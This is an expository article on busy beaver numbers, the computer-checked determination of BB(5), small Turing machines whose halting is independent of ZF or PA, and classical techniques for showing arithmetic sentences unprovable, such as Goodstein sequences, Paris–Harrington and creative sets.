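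Aaronson notes that it takes only about n log n bits to specify the n-state champion, and that these bits contain the answers to the halting problem for all machines with up to n states. To get the answers out, however, we would have to run the champion to the end.

### How the Busy Beaver Challenge determined BB(5)

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. It works on a number x that starts at 0. It replaces x with (5x + 18)/3 if x is divisible by 3 and with (5x + 22)/3 if x leaves remainder 1, and it halts if x leaves remainder 2. The values are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1584, 2646, 4416, 7366 and 12,284, which leaves remainder 2. The machine takes about 5x²/9 steps to replace each x, so these fifteen values take millions of steps.

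Proving that this machine is the champion requires showing that every five-state machine still running after 47,176,870 steps runs forever. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had determined BB(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove it. He had finished his BB(4) proof, published in 1983, by inspecting the printed histories of the last machines until it was "determined to the author's satisfaction" that they would not stop.

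Tristan Stérin, a graduate student, founded the Busy Beaver Challenge in 2022 to settle BB(5) online, and hundreds of people took part, most of them without an academic post. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports the result. The group first reduced the 16.7 trillion tables to 181,385,789 by filling in a table entry only when the run reached it, so that machines that differ only in entries they never use counted as one. They then passed each machine through a series of programs called *deciders*, each of which can show that machines of a certain kind halt or run forever.

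Most of these deciders look for a set of tape configurations that contains the starting configuration, contains no halting configuration, and has no step of the machine leading out of it. A machine with such a set runs forever. For example, take a machine that writes a stroke and moves right whenever it reads a blank, always staying in state A. Let the set contain every configuration in which the machine is in state A and the cell under the head and all cells to its right are blank. Each step leads from one such configuration to another, so the machine never halts. The set is infinite, but we can describe it and check it in a few lines.

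The deciders all failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have found the loop by running it one step at a time. Another needed a Coq proof of almost 7,000 lines. A contributor known only as mxdys finished the whole proof in Coq in 2024. The computer check also guarantees that nobody left a machine out, which is important with so many cases.

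BB(6) is much larger. The notation 2↑↑k means a tower of k twos, so 2↑↑3 is 2 to the power 2², or 16, and 2↑↑4 is 65,536. According to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025), mxdys found a six-state machine in June 2025 that halts after more than 2↑↑(2↑↑65,536) steps. A long run does not require a long proof. For another six-state machine, which runs for more steps than a tower of ten million tens, mxdys wrote a proof that Coq could check.

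The greater obstacle is machines that seem to run forever for no reason that anyone can prove. One of them, *Antihydra*, starts with the number 8 and repeatedly adds half of its current number, rounding down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. That will never happen if odd and even numbers keep turning up about equally often, but nobody can prove that they do. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the project's monthly notes, listed 1,214 undecided six-state machines at the end of February. As of November, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still gave the value of BB(6) as unknown.

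### Machines that search for a contradiction

Many famous conjectures are equivalent to the claim that some search never succeeds. A 25-state machine halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. Another, with 744 states, halts exactly if the Riemann hypothesis, about the zeros of a function connected with prime numbers, is false. Running the second machine for any length of time could not have shown that it never halts, but a proof showed this in November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a more general version of the hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

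Let Z be a machine that goes through the theorems of ZF and halts if it finds 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, Z runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does, because ZF would then prove its own consistency, contrary to the second incompleteness theorem.

If Z has n states, ZF cannot prove any sentence of the form "BB(n) = k" either. Z is still running after k steps, and ZF can prove this by calculation, so a proof of "BB(n) = k" would let ZF prove that Z never halts. The same is true for every larger number of states, since we can add unused states to Z. ZF therefore determines only finitely many busy beaver numbers, and a smaller Z gives a tighter limit on how many.

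A first attempt by Adam Yedidia, in a 2015 thesis that is also called *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, had 340,943 states. The 2016 version with Aaronson has 7,910. Much of the saving came from a change in where they stored the program. If every instruction has its own states, a long program needs a great many. Their machine instead writes the program on its tape as data, then runs it with a small built-in interpreter. It also does not search ZF directly. It tests a statement about graphs by the logician Harvey Friedman, and it depends on a result of his for which there is no published proof. Stefan O'Rear's machines, from the same month, search for a contradiction directly. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* gives the history up to early November 2026:

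| States | Date | Found by | Computer-checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Yedidia and Aaronson | none listed |
| 1,919, then 748 | May 2016 | O'Rear | none listed |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | none listed |
| 643, then 636 | July and August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | none listed |
| 588, then 549 | July 2025 | Andrew Wade | none listed |
| 432 | 19 August 2025 | Wade | none listed |
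| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | none listed |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT | Rocq, by Ketchersid with Claude |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT | Rocq, with GPT and Claude |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Rocq, with Claude |

Rocq is the new name of Coq, ChatGPT is OpenAI's assistant, and Claude is Anthropic's. The records fell from 335 to 215 in ten days. The last three machines are the first on the list with computer-checked proofs, which makes them more trustworthy than the earlier ones, since small mistakes in a table of several hundred states are easy to make and hard to spot.

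Some of the reduction comes from searching a simpler theory that is consistent exactly when ZF is. Ligocki and House, two contributors to the project, explain this for the 432-state machine and O'Rear's earlier one, which omit ZF's axiom of regularity. That axiom rules out, for example, a set whose only member is itself. Without it, we can still pick out the sets that arise in stages from the empty set, and the remaining axioms prove that all the axioms of ZF, including regularity, hold for those sets. So any proof of a contradiction in ZF translates into one that doesn't use regularity. A similar translation, into a narrower class of sets, turns any proof of a contradiction in ZFC into one in ZF. Wade's machine, if it has no bugs, therefore halts exactly if ZFC is inconsistent. The 230-state machine searches a still simpler theory, which seems to have a single axiom schema, according to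 a Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026).

Matthew House built the first machine specifically for PA in February 2026. He replaced the set theory axioms in Wade's machine with a single weaker schema that can still express PA and prove its axioms, which gave a machine with 372 states. The October machines for ZF are smaller and also work for PA. PA can prove that a contradiction in PA would give one in ZF, so if PA proved that the 215-state machine runs forever, it would prove that ZF is consistent, and therefore that PA is.

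The same reasoning lowers the figure for PA to 192. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the project's November notes on a 192-state machine that halts exactly if New Foundations, an alternative set theory proposed by W. V. Quine in 1937, is inconsistent. ChatGPT produced the informal argument behind the machine, and Claude turned it into a proof in Lean. New Foundations is strong enough to contain PA, so PA, if consistent, cannot prove that this machine runs forever. But New Foundations is weaker than ZF, and ZF proves it consistent, so the machine does not lower the figure for ZF.

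The smallest n for which ZF cannot prove the value of BB(n) is between 6 and 215. ZF can reproduce the proof of BB(5), and the 215-state machine shows that ZF cannot prove the value of BB(n) for any n from 215 on. In 2020 Aaronson conjectured that ZF cannot prove the value of BB(20) and that PA cannot prove the value of BB(10). After new lower bounds on BB(6) appeared in 2025, he wondered whether the threshold for ZFC might be as low as 7, 8 or 9.

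Anyone who learned the value of BB(215) could add it to PA as an axiom. PA could then prove that ZF is consistent by simulating the 215-state machine for that number of steps and finding it still running. Aaronson credits this idea to Oscar Cunningham, who pointed out that adding successive busy beaver numbers to PA eventually lets it prove the consistency of every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. No program can produce that sequence of axioms, because it would have to compute BB.

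## How do mathematicians show that a particular statement is unprovable?

No program can compute how long to search for a proof before giving up, but logicians have shown, without any search, that many particular sentences have no proof in PA. Their arguments are ordinary finite proofs, and each relies on an assumption that PA cannot prove.

### Prove the negation

PA proves, by Tennenbaum's argument, that x² = 2y² has no positive solution. If PA is consistent, it therefore cannot also prove that a solution exists. The same reasoning applies to 0 = S0 and every other refutable sentence.

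We have to assume that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent PA would prove every sentence, as Cheng notes in *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026). So a proof that some sentence is unprovable in PA also proves that PA is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency, so there is no sentence, not even 0 = S0, that it can prove to be unprovable in PA.

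Proving the negation is no help with independent sentences, because their negations are unprovable too.

### Find a world where the statement fails

If some axioms hold in a mathematical structure, everything provable from them holds there. Mathematicians can therefore show that a sentence is unprovable from those axioms by describing one structure in which the axioms hold and the sentence fails.

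In pure logic, which has no axioms about any particular subject, a very small world can be enough to show that a sentence is unprovable. For example, the sentence "if every x has some y with R(x, y), then there is one y with R(x, y) for every x" fails in a world with two objects where R(x, y) means "x is the same as y". Each object is the same as itself, but neither is the same as both, so logic does not prove the sentence.

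A program can find this world by checking every small world. With n objects there are n² ordered pairs, and R can hold or fail for each, so there are 2 worlds with one object, 16 with two and 512 with three. The sentence holds in both one-object worlds. It fails in two of the 16 two-object worlds, one where R means "is the same as" and one where R means "is different from".

A program that searches for both proofs and finite counterexamples will eventually settle every sentence that is either provable or false in some finite world. But some sentences are neither. One example is "if nothing is less than itself, and x < z whenever x < y and y < z, then some object has nothing greater than it." This sentence is true in every finite world, because otherwise we could keep moving to greater objects until we returned to one we had already visited, and that object would be less than itself. But the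 sentence is false in the natural numbers, so it has no proof.

Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether the sentence is true in some world with finitely many objects. Given a machine M, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M from a blank tape to a halt, with the objects serving as steps and tape cells. If M halts, its run takes finitely many steps and visits finitely many cells, so the sentence is true in a large enough finite world. If M runs forever, the sentence is not true in any finite world. A program that could decide whether such a world exists would therefore solve the halting problem.

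A sentence fails in some finite world exactly when its negation is true in one, so no program can tell, for every sentence, whether the search for a finite counterexample will succeed. Although a program can list the sentences that fail in some finite world, Post's theorem implies that no program can list the sentences that are true in every finite world.

### Non-standard numbers

PA has no finite worlds, because P1 and P2 make 0, S0, SS0 and so on all different. The natural numbers are a world of PA, so PA proves no false sentence. To show that a true sentence is unprovable, we need a world that contains the natural numbers and other objects.

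We can show that such worlds exist by adding to PA a new constant c and the axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ S0, c ≠ SS0 and so on. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and all of those are true if c is a large enough ordinary number. So the enlarged theory is consistent, and by Gödel's completeness theorem it has a world. In that world c is a *non-standard number*, greater than every ordinary one. There is no smallest non-standard number, because subtracting 1 from any of them gives another. Half of c, rounded down, is also non-standard, and it is smaller than every number reached by subtracting 1 from c an ordinary number of times.

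If PA is consistent, then so is PA + ¬Con(PA), which therefore has a model. The axioms of PA hold in this model but Con(PA) fails, because some number in it passes the test for coding a PA proof of 0 = S0. No ordinary number passes this test, so that number is non-standard and does not code a real proof.

Suppose a world of PA contains non-standard numbers and is countable, so that we can label its objects 0, 1, 2 and so on. Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that, however we label the objects, no program can compute the label of x + y or of x × y from the labels of x and y.

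The proof for addition uses the fact that no separator exists for the programs that output 1 on their own text and the programs that output 0. PA proves that for every k there is a number a such that the n-th prime divides a exactly when n is less than k and program n outputs 1 on its own text within k steps. Suppose k is non-standard. If an ordinary program n outputs 1 on its own text, it does so after an ordinary number of steps, which is less than k, so the n-th prime divides a. If it outputs 0, the n-th prime does not divide a.

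Now suppose a program could add any two objects in the model. Given n, it could compute the n-th prime p and then try every object b with every remainder r below p until it found a pair for which p copies of b plus r add up to a. This search always ends, because PA proves that we can divide any number by p with a remainder. If the program accepted n when r was 0 and rejected it otherwise, it would be a separator, which is impossible.

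A program can look for a counterexample to a sentence about two objects by writing out addition tables, but it cannot do this for a sentence of Peano arithmetic. Logicians instead prove that suitable models exist and reason about them, though they cannot compute in them.

### Worlds of set theory

Logicians also use this method for ZFC. Gödel showed around 1940 that any world of ZFC contains one in which the continuum hypothesis holds, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 how to construct worlds in which it fails. The proof that the hypothesis is independent assumes that ZFC is consistent, since an inconsistent theory has no worlds.

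Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, found a question in the theory of machine learning that also has different answers in different worlds. A learner sees random members of an unknown set from a known collection, and must choose a set from the collection that nearly matches the unknown one. Their example uses an infinite set A and a list of objects outside it, b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. The collection contains every set with a single member and every set made up of A and one of the b's.

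If the learner sees several different members of A, any single-member set would miss nearly everything, so the learner has to choose A together with some bⱼ, without knowing which one to pick. A learner that picks j at random from a long list will seldom do badly. Without randomness, j has to depend on the members the learner sees. This fails if A is extremely large, because by a theorem of Paul Erdős and Richard Rado, A then has an infinite subset from which every sample of a given size, without repeats, leads the learner to the same j. One can then choose an unknown set for which this j is a bad answer.

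The size of A at which this must happen is ℶ_ω, the smallest size greater than those of the natural numbers, the set of all their subsets, the set of all subsets of that, and so on. ZFC does not determine where ℶ_ω comes in the ordered list of infinite sizes. So when A has size ℵ_ω, a learner without randomness exists in some models of ZFC but not in others. Ben-David and colleagues allow the learner to be any function, even an uncomputable one, so the result does not depend on the halting problem.

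### Show that the statement implies Con(PA)

Suppose PA proves X → Con(PA). If PA is consistent, it cannot also prove X, because it would then prove Con(PA) by modus ponens, contrary to the second incompleteness theorem. Gerhard Gentzen found an important statement X with this property in 1936.

It concerns *ordinals*, which extend the counting numbers beyond infinity. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2, … is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω×2, and later ω² and ω^ω. Gentzen needed only the ordinals that can be written as finite sums of powers of ω, such as ω^ω + ω²×3 + 5, with each exponent written the same way. We compare them as we compare whole numbers, looking at the highest power first. The first ordinal beyond all of them is ε₀ ("epsilon-zero"). In *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, Chow (2018) writes them as nested lists, with `[]` for 0, `[[]]` for 1 and `[[[]]]` for ω, to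 show that they need not involve infinite sets.

A sequence of these ordinals cannot keep getting smaller forever. Any step down from ω leads to a finite number, such as 1,000, and then at most 1,000 steps are left. From ω×2 we can go down to ω + 1,000, reach ω in 1,000 more steps, and then choose a new number, such as a million. We can make the descent as long as we like by choosing larger numbers, but each number must be finite.

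Gentzen assigned every proof in PA an ordinal below ε₀ and showed how to convert any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If PA were inconsistent, we could repeat this conversion to get ordinals that decrease forever, which is impossible. So PA is consistent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* stresses that Gentzen's assignment and his conversion are both computable. Except for the claim that the descent must end, logicians have formalised the whole argument in *primitive recursive arithmetic* (PRA), a theory much weaker than PA that most people regard as very safe. PRA therefore proves that if no computable sequence of ordinals below ε₀ decreases forever, then PA is consistent. PA proves this as well, so if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that no such sequence decreases forever.

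Gentzen showed in 1943 that PA proves the principle for all the ordinals below ω, below ω^ω, below ω^(ω^ω), and so on for each tower. But the proofs for taller towers need more complicated induction formulas, and no single proof covers every height.

According to *Five Conferences on Undecidability* (2007), a French mathematician joked that Gentzen had proved the consistency of induction up to ω by using induction up to ε₀. The logician Georg Kreisel answered that PA has induction for every formula, however many quantifiers it contains, while Gentzen used the longer induction only for formulas without quantifiers. Chow adds that PRA together with Gentzen's principle is neither stronger nor weaker than PA, because it proves Con(PA), which PA does not, but lacks PA's induction for complicated formulas.

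### Show that the statement makes a function grow too fast

A computable function is *provably total* in PA if PA proves that some program for it halts on every input. Some computable functions grow faster than any of these. We can define one by running the enumerator and picking out the programs that PA proves to halt on every input. Let f(n) be 1 more than the largest number that the first n of these programs output on input n. PA's theorems are true, so these programs do halt and we can compute f. If g is provably total, its program is somewhere on the list, so f(n) is larger than g(n) from some n onwards. This means f is not provably total. If adding a statement to PA as an axiom would let PA prove that such a fast-growing function is total, PA cannot prove the statement.

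Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris applied this idea to sequences that Reuben Goodstein had studied in 1944. To form a Goodstein sequence, write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way, so that 266 becomes 2^(2^(2+1)) + 2^(2+1) + 2. Replace every 2 with 3 and subtract 1. Write the result with powers of 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with 4, subtract 1, and so on. The number after 266 is about 4.4 × 10³⁸. Starting from 3, the sequence is short:

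| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω for the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 + 1 | ω + 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | ω |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the 3 is the base, so it becomes a 4 before we subtract 1. In the third row, 3 is smaller than the base, so we only subtract 1 each time.

The Goodstein sequence from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109. At base 5 the number is 60 = 2×5² + 2×5. The next step replaces each 5 with 6 and subtracts 1, which gives 2×6² + 2×6 − 1 = 2×6² + 6 + 5. The final 5 then falls by one at each step and reaches 0 at base 11, leaving 2×11² + 11. The next step breaks up the remaining 11 in the same way, and by base 23 only 2×23² is left. The base plus 1 doubles each time the last term reaches 0, going from 6 to 12 to 24.

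The next step has to break up one of the squares, giving 24² + 23×24 + 23. It takes 24 doublings to use up everything except the remaining square, and by then the base plus 1 is 24 × 2²⁴ = 402,653,184. Breaking up this last square costs another 402,653,184 doublings. The sequence therefore reaches 0 when the base plus 1 is

402,653,184 × 2^402,653,184 = 3 × 2^402,653,211,

which is after 3 × 2^402,653,211 − 3 steps. This number has 121,210,695 digits.

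Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0. The last column of the table shows why. Replacing the base with ω turns each number into an ordinal below ε₀. Raising the base doesn't change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. From 4, the ordinals begin with ω^ω, ω²×2 + ω×2 + 2 and ω²×2 + ω×2 + 1. A sequence that never reached 0 would give ordinals that decrease forever, which is impossible.

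For each starting number, "this number's Goodstein sequence reaches 0" is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves it. Kirby and Paris showed in *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic* (1982) that PA does not prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0.

The shortest proof of their theorem uses a hierarchy of functions. The first is F₀(n) = n + 1, and the value of the next function at n is the result of applying the current one n times, starting from n. This gives F₁(n) = 2n and F₂(n) = n × 2ⁿ. For F₃(3), we apply F₂ three times, starting from 3, and get 24, then 402,653,184, then 3 × 2^402,653,211, the same numbers that appeared in the sequence from 4. The hierarchy continues with F_ω(n) = Fₙ(n) and a similar definition for every ordinal up to ε₀.

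Work by Kreisel, Stanley Wainer and Helmut Schwichtenberg showed that every function that PA can prove total eventually stays below some function on the ladder before F_ε₀. Cichon (1983), in *A short proof of two recently discovered independence results*, used such results to show that the lengths of Goodstein sequences grow too fast for PA to prove that every sequence ends. Caicedo (2007), in *Goodstein's function*, calculated these lengths in terms of the ladder. The argument assumes that PA is sound enough for its proofs of totality to be correct, since an inconsistent PA would prove every function total.

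Kirby and Paris's own proof used non-standard numbers. They cut off a non-standard world of PA so that the part below the cut was still a world of PA. This part contained a tower of c twos, for some non-standard c, but no number large enough to count the steps of the Goodstein sequence that starts from that tower. So in this smaller world the axioms of PA hold and Goodstein's theorem fails.

The same paper describes a game in which Hercules fights a hydra, a tree whose tips are its heads. At stage n Hercules cuts off a head, and n new copies of part of the tree grow from a point further down. He always wins in the end, whichever heads he chooses, but PA cannot prove even that every strategy a program can follow wins.

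Logicians have since found Goodstein-like processes for stronger theories. In *Goodstein at the Second Threshold*, Gjetaj and Weiermann (2026) write numbers using much faster-growing functions in place of powers. Their process always ends, but the theory ID₂, which adds strong axioms about inductively defined sets to PA, cannot prove this.

### The Paris–Harrington theorem

Paris and Leo Harrington had published a similar result in 1977. Their statement changes one detail of a theorem of Frank Ramsey. Ramsey's theorem covers any group size m, number of colours c and target size n. It says that if N is large enough and we colour each group of m numbers below N with one of the c colours, then we can find a set H of at least n of those numbers in which every group of m has the same colour. PA can prove this.

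Paris and Harrington added the condition that H must have more members than its smallest member. The set {3, 7, 8, 20} satisfies this, since it has four members and the smallest is 3, but {5, 6, 9} does not. The new statement is also true. PA proves it for each particular choice of m, n and c, but does not prove the general statement.

The earlier survey by Cheng reports that PA proves the Paris–Harrington statement equivalent to "every Σ1 sentence that PA proves is true", the arithmetical version of Σ1-soundness. Kirby and Paris's statements are also equivalent to it. The Paris–Harrington statement implies Con(PA), because an inconsistent PA would prove false Σ1 sentences, so its unprovability in PA also follows from the second incompleteness theorem. Even PA + Con(PA) does not prove it. So a statement about colours that does not mention proofs has the same strength over PA as a statement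 about which sentences PA proves.

### A tiling statement

The Goodstein and Paris–Harrington statements have the form "for every x there is a y", with no limit on how large y may be. Con(PA) has a simpler form, "every number passes a certain mechanical test". Harvey Friedman and Harrington asked for a natural mathematical statement of this form that is true but unprovable in PA. Saharon Shelah claimed to have found one in the 1980s, but Valderrama Hernández later found a gap in his argument.

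*A true Π⁰₁ sentence independence of PA* (Golshani, 2026) gives a statement about tiles that neither PA nor ZFC proves. Rachel Greenfeld and Terence Tao had shown that the problem of covering a repeating region with shifted copies of two finite shapes, without overlaps, can encode the run of any machine. Golshani uses the two shapes that encode a machine that halts exactly if a certain Rosser sentence is false. The whole region can be covered exactly when, for every n, the central square extending n cells in each direction can be covered. For each n, a program can check this by trying finitely many arrangements, so the sentence "every central square has a covering" has the simple form. It is also true.

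Golshani used AI to sketch the proof of the encoding step. The sentence is about tiles, but a geometer would not happen to study these shapes, because they encode a logical sentence. Whether that counts as natural is debatable.

### What the proofs rely on

A checker can verify any of these arguments once someone has written it out in full, but it cannot do so in PA alone. ZFC is enough for all the results about PA, and much weaker theories are enough for most. Often the only extra assumption is consistency. PA proves that if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove Con(PA), and it also proves that if ZFC is consistent, then ZFC does not settle the continuum hypothesis. Anyone who doubts such a result is therefore doubting that the theory is consistent.

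A few mathematicians have doubted that even PA is consistent. Chow recounts that Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, suggested in a 2010 lecture that someone might find a contradiction in PA. About a year later Edward Nelson announced a proof that even a small part of PRA was inconsistent. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao each found a fatal error, and Nelson withdrew the claim, but he still regarded the consistency of PA as an open problem.

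Chow replies that every consistency proof assumes something, and that a theory's proof of its own consistency would not reassure anyone who doubted the theory. But a proof can show how much else a doubter would have to give up. Someone who rejects the usual proof, which relies on the axioms of PA being true of the natural numbers, can still accept Gentzen's. Friedman argues that a contradiction in PA would lead to one in a weak base theory combined with a principle mathematicians use routinely, that every bounded infinite sequence of fractions has a subsequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another.

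Some other sentences about whole numbers need much stronger assumptions. Friedman has constructed sentences that ZFC cannot prove and whose proofs need *large cardinal* axioms, which assert that there are infinite sets too big for ZFC to prove they exist. Cheng (2026) argues that our grounds for accepting an independent sentence therefore vary with the strength of the axioms needed to prove it. Con(PA) has very good support, but someone who doubts large cardinals has no proof that Friedman's sentences are true.

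## Why does every correct list of unprovable statements leave some out?

No program can list every sentence that PA does not prove, but a program can easily list infinitely many of them. If PA is consistent, it does not prove the negation of any of its theorems, so the program can enumerate PA's theorems and put ¬ in front of each one. Every sentence that PA refutes is logically equivalent to one on this list.

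The independent sentences are harder to list. A program can list infinitely many of them too, such as Con(PA) ∧ 0 = 0, Con(PA) ∧ S0 = S0 and so on. But no program can list exactly the independent sentences, because adding the refutable sentences to its list would give a list of everything PA does not prove, which no program can produce.

Any program that lists only unprovable sentences must miss some of them. Post's 1944 lecture contains the stronger result that we can use the program's text to compute a particular unprovable sentence it misses.

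### Finding a missed sentence

Let W be a program that lists sentences, none of which PA proves. We write a program M that does the following:

    run W
    if W ever prints the sentence "M halts", stop

Here "M halts" is the arithmetical sentence h_M.

Suppose W prints h_M. Then M stops, so h_M is a true Σ1 sentence. PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, so it proves h_M. But W prints only sentences that PA does not prove, so W never prints h_M.

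Therefore M runs forever, so h_M is false. PA is Σ1-sound, so it does not prove h_M. This makes h_M an unprovable sentence that is missing from W.

The argument works for any program W that never prints a provable sentence, even one that contains every published independence proof or searches for new ones in some clever way. It can fail if W prints a provable sentence. For example, a program that prints every sentence also prints h_M, and then M halts.

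We can apply this to the list of negated theorems. The formula ∃x φ(x) abbreviates ¬∀x ¬φ(x), so h_M is on that list exactly when PA proves ∀x ¬φ(x), the statement that M never halts. For this list, M searches for a PA proof that M never halts, and stops if it finds one. By the argument above, M never finds one, so PA proves neither that M halts nor that it doesn't. This is close to Gödel's proof, because "M never halts" is true exactly when PA does not prove it.

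For any other W, we can merge its list with the negated theorems before we build M. The missed sentence is then always independent.

### How a program can use its own text

M has to look for a sentence about M, and a text can't contain a complete copy of itself along with other material. M can instead construct its own text while it runs. To see how, take this program D:

    on input t:
        let m be the program "run t on input t"
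        write out the sentence h_m
        run W, and stop if it ever prints h_m

Let M be the program "run D on input D". When M runs, D receives its own text as t, so the program m is "run D on input D". This is M, so D writes out the sentence h_M.

The same trick works in English. Anyone who obeys the following instruction writes out the instruction itself:

Write this text, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write this text, then write it again in quotation marks:"

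Kleene proved in 1938 that any program can use its own text in this way. His *recursion theorem* states that for every computable function f with two inputs, there is a program z that gives f(z, x) on every input x. *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) gives the proof in one line. Let S(t, y) be the program we get from program t by fixing its first input as y. Let e be a program that takes t and x and computes f(S(t, t), x). Then let z = S(e, e). Running z on x means running e on the inputs e and x, which gives f(S(e, e), x) = f(z, x).

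Moschovakis reports that when some of Kleene's students asked him how he had found this, he answered, perhaps jokingly, that he had just "fiddled around" with S. If we choose f(z, x) = z, the theorem gives a program that prints its own text.

### A construction that needs only consistency

The last step of the argument about M used the Σ1-soundness of PA. A consistent theory with false axioms, such as PA + ¬Con(PA), might prove h_M even though M runs forever. We can avoid this problem by using the sentences s_p, which we also used to show that such theories are undecidable. PA proves s_p if program p outputs 1 on its own text, and refutes s_p if p outputs 0.

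Let T be any consistent theory in the language of PA that contains PA and has axioms a program can list. Let W be a program that lists only sentences that T does not prove. We write a program q:

    on input p:
        run the enumerator for T and the program W side by side
        if the enumerator prints s_p, output 0 and stop
        if the enumerator prints ¬s_p, or W prints s_p, output 1 and stop

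Suppose we run q on its own text. If it outputs 0, then T proves s_q, but PA refutes s_q, so T does too, and T is inconsistent. If it outputs 1, then PA proves s_q, so T does too. Then T cannot also prove ¬s_q, and W cannot have printed s_q, so nothing could have made q output 1. Therefore q runs forever, T neither proves nor refutes s_q, and W never prints it.

John Myhill published a theorem of this kind in 1955. Moschovakis uses the recursion theorem to prove it for every consistent theory that contains Q and has axioms a program can list, and notes that it extends to ZFC. *Effective Inseparability and Some Applications in Meta-Mathematics* (Cheng, 2022) discusses the closely related fact that the provable and refutable sentences of PA are *effectively inseparable*. This means that if one program's list includes every provable sentence, another's includes every refutable sentence, and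 the lists do not overlap, then we can compute a sentence that is on neither list.

### Creative and simple sets

Post called an r.e. set *creative* if there is a program that, given the text of any program that lists only non-members of the set, computes a non-member that the list misses. Our construction does this for the theorems of PA, so the set of those theorems is creative. The complement of a creative set is called *productive*, so the set of sentences that PA does not prove is productive.

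Post described a different kind of undecidable r.e. set. He called an r.e. set *simple* if its complement is infinite but no program can list an infinite subset of that complement. To construct such a set S, he numbered all the programs that list positive whole numbers and ran them side by side. The first time program i printed a number greater than 2i, he put that number into S.

If a program lists infinitely many numbers, it eventually prints one large enough to go into S, and S then contains a number from its list. So no program can list infinitely many non-members of S. There are still infinitely many non-members, because each program contributes at most one number to S, and program n's number must be greater than 2n. Program 5 and all later programs contribute only numbers greater than 10, so at most four of the numbers from 1 to 10 are in S. In the same way, at most n of the first 2n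 + 2 numbers are in S.

Another, more natural example is the set of all texts that are longer than some program that prints them. Suppose a program W could list infinitely many texts outside this set. For a large enough number n, the program "run W and print the first text longer than n symbols" would be shorter than the text it prints, because writing down n takes few digits. That text would then be in the set, so W's list would be wrong.

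For creative sets, by contrast, we can always list infinitely many non-members. We start with an empty list, compute a non-member that isn't on it, add it, and repeat. Post described creative and simple sets as "poles apart" for this reason. He also drew a consequence for logic. If S is simple, PA can prove "n is not in S" for only finitely many n, although infinitely many of these sentences are true. Adding true axioms that a program can list may make more of these sentences provable, but still only finitely many.

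Myhill proved that creative sets are the hardest r.e. sets, in the sense that if C is creative and B is any r.e. set, a program can translate each item x into an item that is in C exactly when x is in B. We already have such a translation from the halting problem to the theorems of PA, since PA proves h_M exactly when M halts.

Myhill's general proof uses the recursion theorem. Let u be the program that finds missed non-members of C. For each x, we write a program z that waits for x to appear in B and then lists only the item that u computes from z's own text. We translate x into that item.

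If x is not in B, z lists nothing. An empty list contains no mistakes, so u gives a non-member of C. If x is in B, z lists only the item u gives. If that item were not in C, z's list would be correct, and u would have to give an item not on it. But the item is on the list, so it must be in C.

According to Moschovakis, another result of Myhill's shows that a program can pair off all the sentences of arithmetic with all the sentences of set theory so that theorems of PA are paired with theorems of ZFC, and unprovable sentences with unprovable sentences. This is possible even though ZFC proves far more about numbers than PA does, because the pairing does not depend on what the sentences mean.

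A theory and all its consistent extensions can be undecidable without the theory's set of theorems being creative. *There Are No Minimal Effectively Inseparable Theories* (Cheng, 2022) cites an example. No program can list exactly the sentences that such a theory does not prove, but no program can find a missed sentence for every correct list either.

### Using ZFC to detect unprovability in PA

ZFC can prove that PA does not prove Con(PA), Goodstein's theorem or the Paris–Harrington statement. We can therefore list sentences unprovable in PA with a program W that goes through the theorems of ZFC and prints φ whenever it finds one of the form "PA does not prove φ".

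If ZFC is consistent, W prints only sentences that PA cannot prove. Suppose W printed φ but PA proved φ. ZFC could then prove "PA proves φ" by checking the proof, so it would prove both this sentence and its negation. W also prints every sentence that PA refutes, because ZFC proves that PA is consistent.

The program M built from this W searches for a ZFC proof that PA does not prove that M halts. If ZFC is consistent, M never finds such a proof and runs forever. So PA does not prove h_M, but ZFC cannot prove this.

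ZFC can't prove that M never halts either. ZFC proves that PA is Σ1-sound, so if it also proved that M never halts, it would prove that PA does not prove h_M, and W would print h_M.

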